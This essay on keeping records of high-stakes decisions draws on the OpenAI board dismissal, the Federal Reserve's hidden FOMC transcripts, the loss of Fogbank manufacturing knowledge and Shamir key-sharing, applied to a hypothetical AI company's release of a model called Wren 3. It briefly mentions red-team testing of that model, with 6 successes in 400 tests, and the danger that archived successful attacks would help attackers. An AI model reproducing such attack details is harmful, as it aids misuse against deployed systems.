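The witnesses were recalling events from about three years earlier, and several had a stake in the case. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Altman was a defendant, and Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati is harder to dismiss as an opponent, since she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Musk lost in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).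 The jury was not asked to decide what directors had known about ChatGPT or GPT-4, so its verdict does not settle any row of the table.

OpenAI has had one chance to settle these questions from documents. According to OpenAI (2023), a committee made up of Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal and oversaw the review. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. WilmerHale found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, that the board had described its reasons accurately in public, and that it had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The firm concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

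The summary does not mention ChatGPT's launch or the safety board. It states that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, which is a finding about the directors' motive. This finding is compatible with Hagey's account, because a director who hears something untrue about a safety approval may stop trusting the person who said it without thinking the product is dangerous.

It is unclear from outside whether WilmerHale's review produced a written report. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the firm had submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only briefings to the committee. If there were only briefings, much of what WilmerHale concluded exists in the memories of a few people, one of whom, Summers, left the board in November 2025.

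Of the nine directors in office when ChatGPT launched in 2022, only Adam D'Angelo was still on the board a year later, though Altman rejoined in March 2024. A reviewer who wants to know what the board had heard must now ask people who have left, some of them on bad terms with the company. Private messages can fill some gaps. Fortune (2026) describes an exchange, shown to jurors, from the days after Altman's dismissal. Altman asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", and Murati told him they were very bad. The exchange shows what she thought at the time, but people don't usually write such messages to explain a decision.

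### Transcripts in four locked drawers

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. For 17 years its staff kept word-for-word transcripts of its meetings that many of its members did not know about. Todd (2016) recounts this history in *A Corollary of Accountability*. He wrote it for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, whose president sits on the committee, so his sympathy for the Federal Reserve (the Fed) is to be expected.

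Until 1976 the staff wrote a memorandum of each discussion, which named the speakers and became public after five years. A law student sued in 1975 to see the memoranda sooner. The chairman, Arthur Burns, feared that they would attract more lawsuits and persuaded the committee to stop producing them. The document that replaced them named nobody and relied on phrases such as "a number of members felt". For the January 1977 meeting it ran to 31 pages, compared with 123 for the memorandum a year earlier.

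Burns apparently also told the staff to keep the rough transcripts they typed from tapes of the meetings, in case the committee had to recreate the memoranda. Nobody cancelled the instruction. Stephen Axilrod, a senior official until 1986, later said he had looked for someone to authorise destroying the transcripts, but that nobody would after the scandal over President Nixon's tapes. The transcripts ended up in four locked file drawers near the chairman's office.

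In the autumn of 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, asked members of the FOMC what records of their meetings they knew of. On a conference call on 5 October, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told them that staff taped the meetings and kept unedited transcripts. The members went on discussing whether to bring back the old memoranda, and either did not understand him or did not see why it mattered. When Greenspan raised the subject again on 15 October, the president of the Chicago Fed realised that he would have to rewrite his testimony. Ed Boehne, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, said the rules were "different from what people have proceeded on" for roughly 15 years.

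It is still unclear who knew what. Todd thinks some governors had probably known for years. A former participant, who had assumed the microphones in the table were for amplification, wrote in Forbes that only one person knew. Greenspan told his colleagues on a call on 15 October that he had found out a year earlier, but later said he had learned of the complete transcripts while preparing his testimony. This apparent discrepancy is known only because the call was recorded. He may have meant that he learned how far back the transcripts went only while preparing his testimony.

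The recording also helped the Fed answer a more serious charge, Gonzalez's accusation that it had conspired to mislead Congress. The Texas Observer (1994) wrote that no Fed witness had told his committee about the full transcripts at its hearing on 19 October. Todd quotes Greenspan's opening statement, which did mention an unedited transcript that staff kept "under lock and key", but the quoted passage does not mention that the drawers held 17 years of them. The Fed let congressional staff from both parties listen to the tape of the 15 October call. Gonzalez did not change his mind, but Boehne thought the tape showed there was no conspiracy.

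Gonzalez's staff then found 3,000 pages of transcripts from 1976 to 1978 in Gerald Ford's presidential library. If the Fed had destroyed its own copies, this part of the record would have survived by luck. Other parts were already lost when Fed staff prepared the 1988 transcripts for publication, more than five years after the meetings. The transcripts from the middle of that year were "a garbled mess" because the recording equipment had malfunctioned.

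The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) considered replacing the transcripts with tidier summaries and destroying the originals, but it could not do so on its own authority. Mattingly and Kohn (1993) advised in *Public Release of Information About FOMC Meetings* that federal agencies need the approval of the Archivist of the United States to destroy records, and must transfer permanent ones to the National Archives within 30 years. A company needs no such approval, so the people who keep its records can destroy them once any retention period set by law has ended, unless they have a duty to preserve them as evidence.

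Mattingly and Kohn listed options for releasing the old transcripts after delays of three to 30 years. The committee chose five years, mainly because Greenspan and others thought this was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend, and in 1995 it adopted the same delay for future meetings. Because the Fed publishes a whole year's transcripts together, some come out about six years after the meeting. Before publication, staff remove confidential information about companies, individuals and foreign central banks.

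Lawrence Lindsey, a Fed governor, objected that the Fed was changing the rules after people had spoken in confidence. He would have preferred never to release the old transcripts. A company can avoid this unfairness by telling everyone in the room that it is making a record, who may read it, and when others will see it.

### How members spoke once they knew

FOMC members had predicted that publication would harm their discussions. According to a December 1992 staff memo, since released by the Federal Reserve, they expected a tape or literal transcript to be especially restrictive. They also thought companies and foreign central banks would share less with them in confidence.

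Because so many members did not know about the transcripts before October 1993, researchers can compare how they spoke before and after finding out. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) starts from a model of committee members who care about their careers. In the model, a member who has good reason to disagree with the chairman speaks up in private but is more likely to go along in public, out of worry that outsiders will take disagreement for poor judgment.

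The transcripts fitted this prediction. Members challenged Greenspan's position less often after 1993, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008). The researchers add in a VoxEU article that members had often interrupted and spoken off the cuff before 1993 but relied more on prepared statements afterwards. Much of this would not have appeared in voting records. In an earlier study of the transcripts, Meade found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals in discussion about 30% of the time but voted against them only about 7.5% of the time.

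A simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. In February 1994 the Fed raised interest rates for the first time in five years and began announcing such decisions immediately. Either change could have affected the debate.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics, then compared how the speech of newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. Both groups faced the same economy and the same announcements, but newer members had less established reputations, so publication should have affected them more. The method works if nothing else at the time affected newer members differently.

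Newer members changed more than longer-serving ones. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and used more figures, which suggests that they had prepared better. When it discussed how to set interest rates, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan. Newer members also gained influence, which the researchers measured by whether later speakers took up their topics. The researchers concluded from this that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

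Neither study shows whether the committee set better or worse interest rates as a result. For a company that keeps a full record of its meetings, the most useful finding is that members prepared better for one part of the meeting and conformed more in the other. Larkfield could let its staff prepare the evidence as carefully as they like, then have each write down a probability and any objection before Calder gives her view.

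### Fogbank and knowledge that nobody wrote down

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

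*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make the material. It had kept few records, and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop an alternative and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay and cost, because the agency also opened its new factory about a year late.

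In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration had considered replacing Fogbank with a material that was easier to make. It dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It also used a small pilot plant less than planned, so it missed a chance to discover the problems before full production.

The NNSA disputed the finding about lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's statement that it "did not lose the recipe", although the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. Both accounts could be broadly right, because a surviving recipe may not be enough to repeat the work. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points to an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that explains what went wrong. An impurity in the original raw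 material was essential, but the modern process removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered.

They could not have written down a fact they did not know, but a sample of their raw material would have preserved it. For the same reason, Larkfield should keep the full transcripts of its 400 tests of Wren 3, along with the result of 6 successes, the exact version of the model and the software that ran it. Suppose that in 2027 the testers all understood that code counted as harmful only if it ran. A new team in 2037 that counts harmful code whether or not it runs might find 15 successes in the same transcripts and accuse the first team of hiding nine. One written sentence about the counting rule would prevent the accusation. Without it, the transcripts would at least show that nine of the programs did not run.

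A thorough record can also be forgotten, so somebody has to know that it exists and what is in it. Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented everything it did from 1952 to 1989. After it shut down, people boxed up the documents and sent them to a vault, where they were "nearly forgotten", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

People also need working equipment to read digital files. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on special video discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. By 2002 so few machines could play the discs that researchers had to imitate the old computer in software. Hashes and timestamps do not solve this problem, because they only show that nobody has altered a file. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a plain-text or paper copy of each decision record and moving the test files to new formats every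 few years.

Keeping every record can be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that when Los Alamos began collecting blueprints, test data and accounts of how and why its weapons were built, arms control advocates objected that much of this knowledge was better forgotten. An archive of every successful attack on a model's safeguards would also be useful to an attacker. Larkfield could keep the decision record for decades and destroy the most dangerous transcripts sooner, as long as it records what it destroyed, when and why.

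### How long a group remembers

Suppose five people make a decision, and each of them has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that a particular member is still there after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of the five remains is

$$1-\left(1-0.8^{10}\right)^5\approx 0.43$$

Even when someone remains after ten years, a reviewer usually has only one person's account. The chance that two or more remain, so that the reviewer can compare their memories, is about 9%. After five years, the chance that at least one remains is still 86%, so most of the loss comes in the second half of the decade.

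These figures assume that people leave independently of one another, but a single dispute removed most of OpenAI's board. If there were a 10% chance each year that the whole group left together, and each member's overall chance of leaving stayed at 20% a year, the chance that anyone remains after ten years would fall from 43% to 29%. If members always left together, it would be 11%, the same as for one person.

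Reviewers later want to understand the kind of dispute that makes everyone leave a group. The people they most need to ask are therefore the most likely to have left, so the written record matters most for decisions that divided the group.

### Sharing a key among five custodians

Larkfield could encrypt its confidential records and give five people a share of the key, so that none of them can open the files alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to split a key and choose how many shares are needed to recover it. In the small example below, any three of the five shares are enough.

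Let the key be 7. Someone picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and calculates 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The five results (12, 21, 34, 51 and 72) are the shares. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work back to its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. With the shares for 1, 2 and 3 the sum is

$$3\times 12-3\times 21+34=7$$

The custodians who hold 12 and 21 can't recover the key without a third share, because each possible third share would give a different key. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

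The table compares options for how many of the five custodians should be required to open the record. For each custodian, the assumed chance of being reachable when needed is 90%, and the assumed chance of being willing to open the record improperly, perhaps to sell it, is 5%. These chances are treated as independent across custodians.

| Shares needed | Chance that enough custodians can be reached | Chance that enough would open it improperly |
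|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99.99% | 23% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59% | Less than 0.0001% |

Requiring all five would make the record unavailable about two times in five. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise, with less than a 1% chance of the record being unavailable and about a one in 900 chance of abuse.

Again, assuming independence makes the result look better than it is. All five custodians might keep their shares in the same password manager, or a lawyer might instruct them all not to cooperate. Suppose each custodian is still reachable 90% of the time overall, but there is a 5% chance of an event that puts all five out of reach. The chance of reaching at least three falls from 99% to 95%, so failure becomes about six times as likely. The chance of reaching all five rises from 59% to 72%, because the custodians' absences now tend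 to coincide. Abuse can also have a common cause, such as a chief executive to whom all five report.

Larkfield should therefore choose custodians who work for different organisations and use different software. It must also replace them as they leave. If 20% of custodians leave each year and can't be reached afterwards, the chance of finding at least three of the original five is about 43% after three years and less than 1% after ten. Each departing custodian needs to hand over a working share, or the remaining ones need to issue a new set while there are still at least three of them.

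### Protecting the record and keeping its secrets

Shared keys protect a record from one careless or dishonest person, but they don't help if the group never wrote a proper record. Larkfield could combine shared keys with five other measures, each of which would require it to give up some confidentiality.

| Measure | What it guards against | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Outside deposit | The group altering, losing or hiding its only copy | Another body holds the record, and may leak it or have to give it to a court |
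| Staggered terms | Everyone leaving in the same year | Each newcomer learns the secrets |
| Test retrievals | Lost keys, unreadable files and records that make no sense | The testers read what they open |
| Handover statements | Knowledge that departing members never wrote down | A frank new document that an opposing lawyer would like to see |
| Timed release | Secrecy that lasts because nobody ends it | Outsiders eventually read the record, so its authors write more cautiously |

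An outside organization, such as an archive, a university or a regulator, could hold a copy of the records. If the copy is encrypted and other people hold the key, the organization cannot leak the contents, but it also cannot notice that a page is blank. Larkfield can partly solve this by giving it an unencrypted list of the records due each quarter, so that it can report missing files. The company's own law firm would be a poor choice because it takes instructions from the people whose decisions the records describe.

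If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, every newcomer joins four people who have already served for between one and four years. The original members will all have left after five years unless the company reappoints them, so staggered terms let members pass on explanations of past decisions but do not keep the people who witnessed them. Fifteen people would learn the secrets over ten years, about as many as in a group of five that loses 20% of its members a year through ordinary turnover. Fixed terms also do not prevent a dispute from emptying the board.

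Once a year, someone who did not write the records should test them by picking a few at random, asking three custodians to open them, and trying to say what was decided, by whom and why. If one record in ten cannot be opened, testing five gives a 41% chance of finding at least one that can't, and testing 22 gives a 90% chance. Opening a dummy file would test the keys without revealing anything, but it would not show whether a stranger can follow a real record. The FOMC could have learned of its garbled tapes in 1988 if someone had tried to read a few of that summer's transcripts.

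Handover statements take little effort and are probably the most neglected of these measures. A departing member writes down what the group understood but never recorded, which records seem incomplete, where other copies are, and who now has the member's share of the key. Members who leave after a dispute have little time or inclination to write one, so the company should ask for an update every year rather than wait for a resignation.

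**Timed release.** The FOMC issues a statement soon after each meeting, minutes a few weeks later and transcripts after five years (Federal Reserve, *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*). Data monitoring committees in clinical trials also delay the release of their closed minutes. An AI company could announce a decision and name its owner the same day, publish redacted reasons within weeks and release the full record after five years, minus any details that would still help an attacker. It should set the publication date when it makes the decision and let only someone outside the group postpone it, because the people who decided will usually find a reason to delay.

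No company can guarantee that a record will stay closed until the date set for opening it. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working with Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that nobody would hear the tapes while they were alive. In 2011 British authorities asked for some of the tapes as evidence about a murder, and American courts ordered the college to hand over part of the collection. Larkfield can tell Essery that it will not publish his objection to the release of Wren 3 before 30 April 2032, but it should also tell him that a court could order the company to hand it over sooner.
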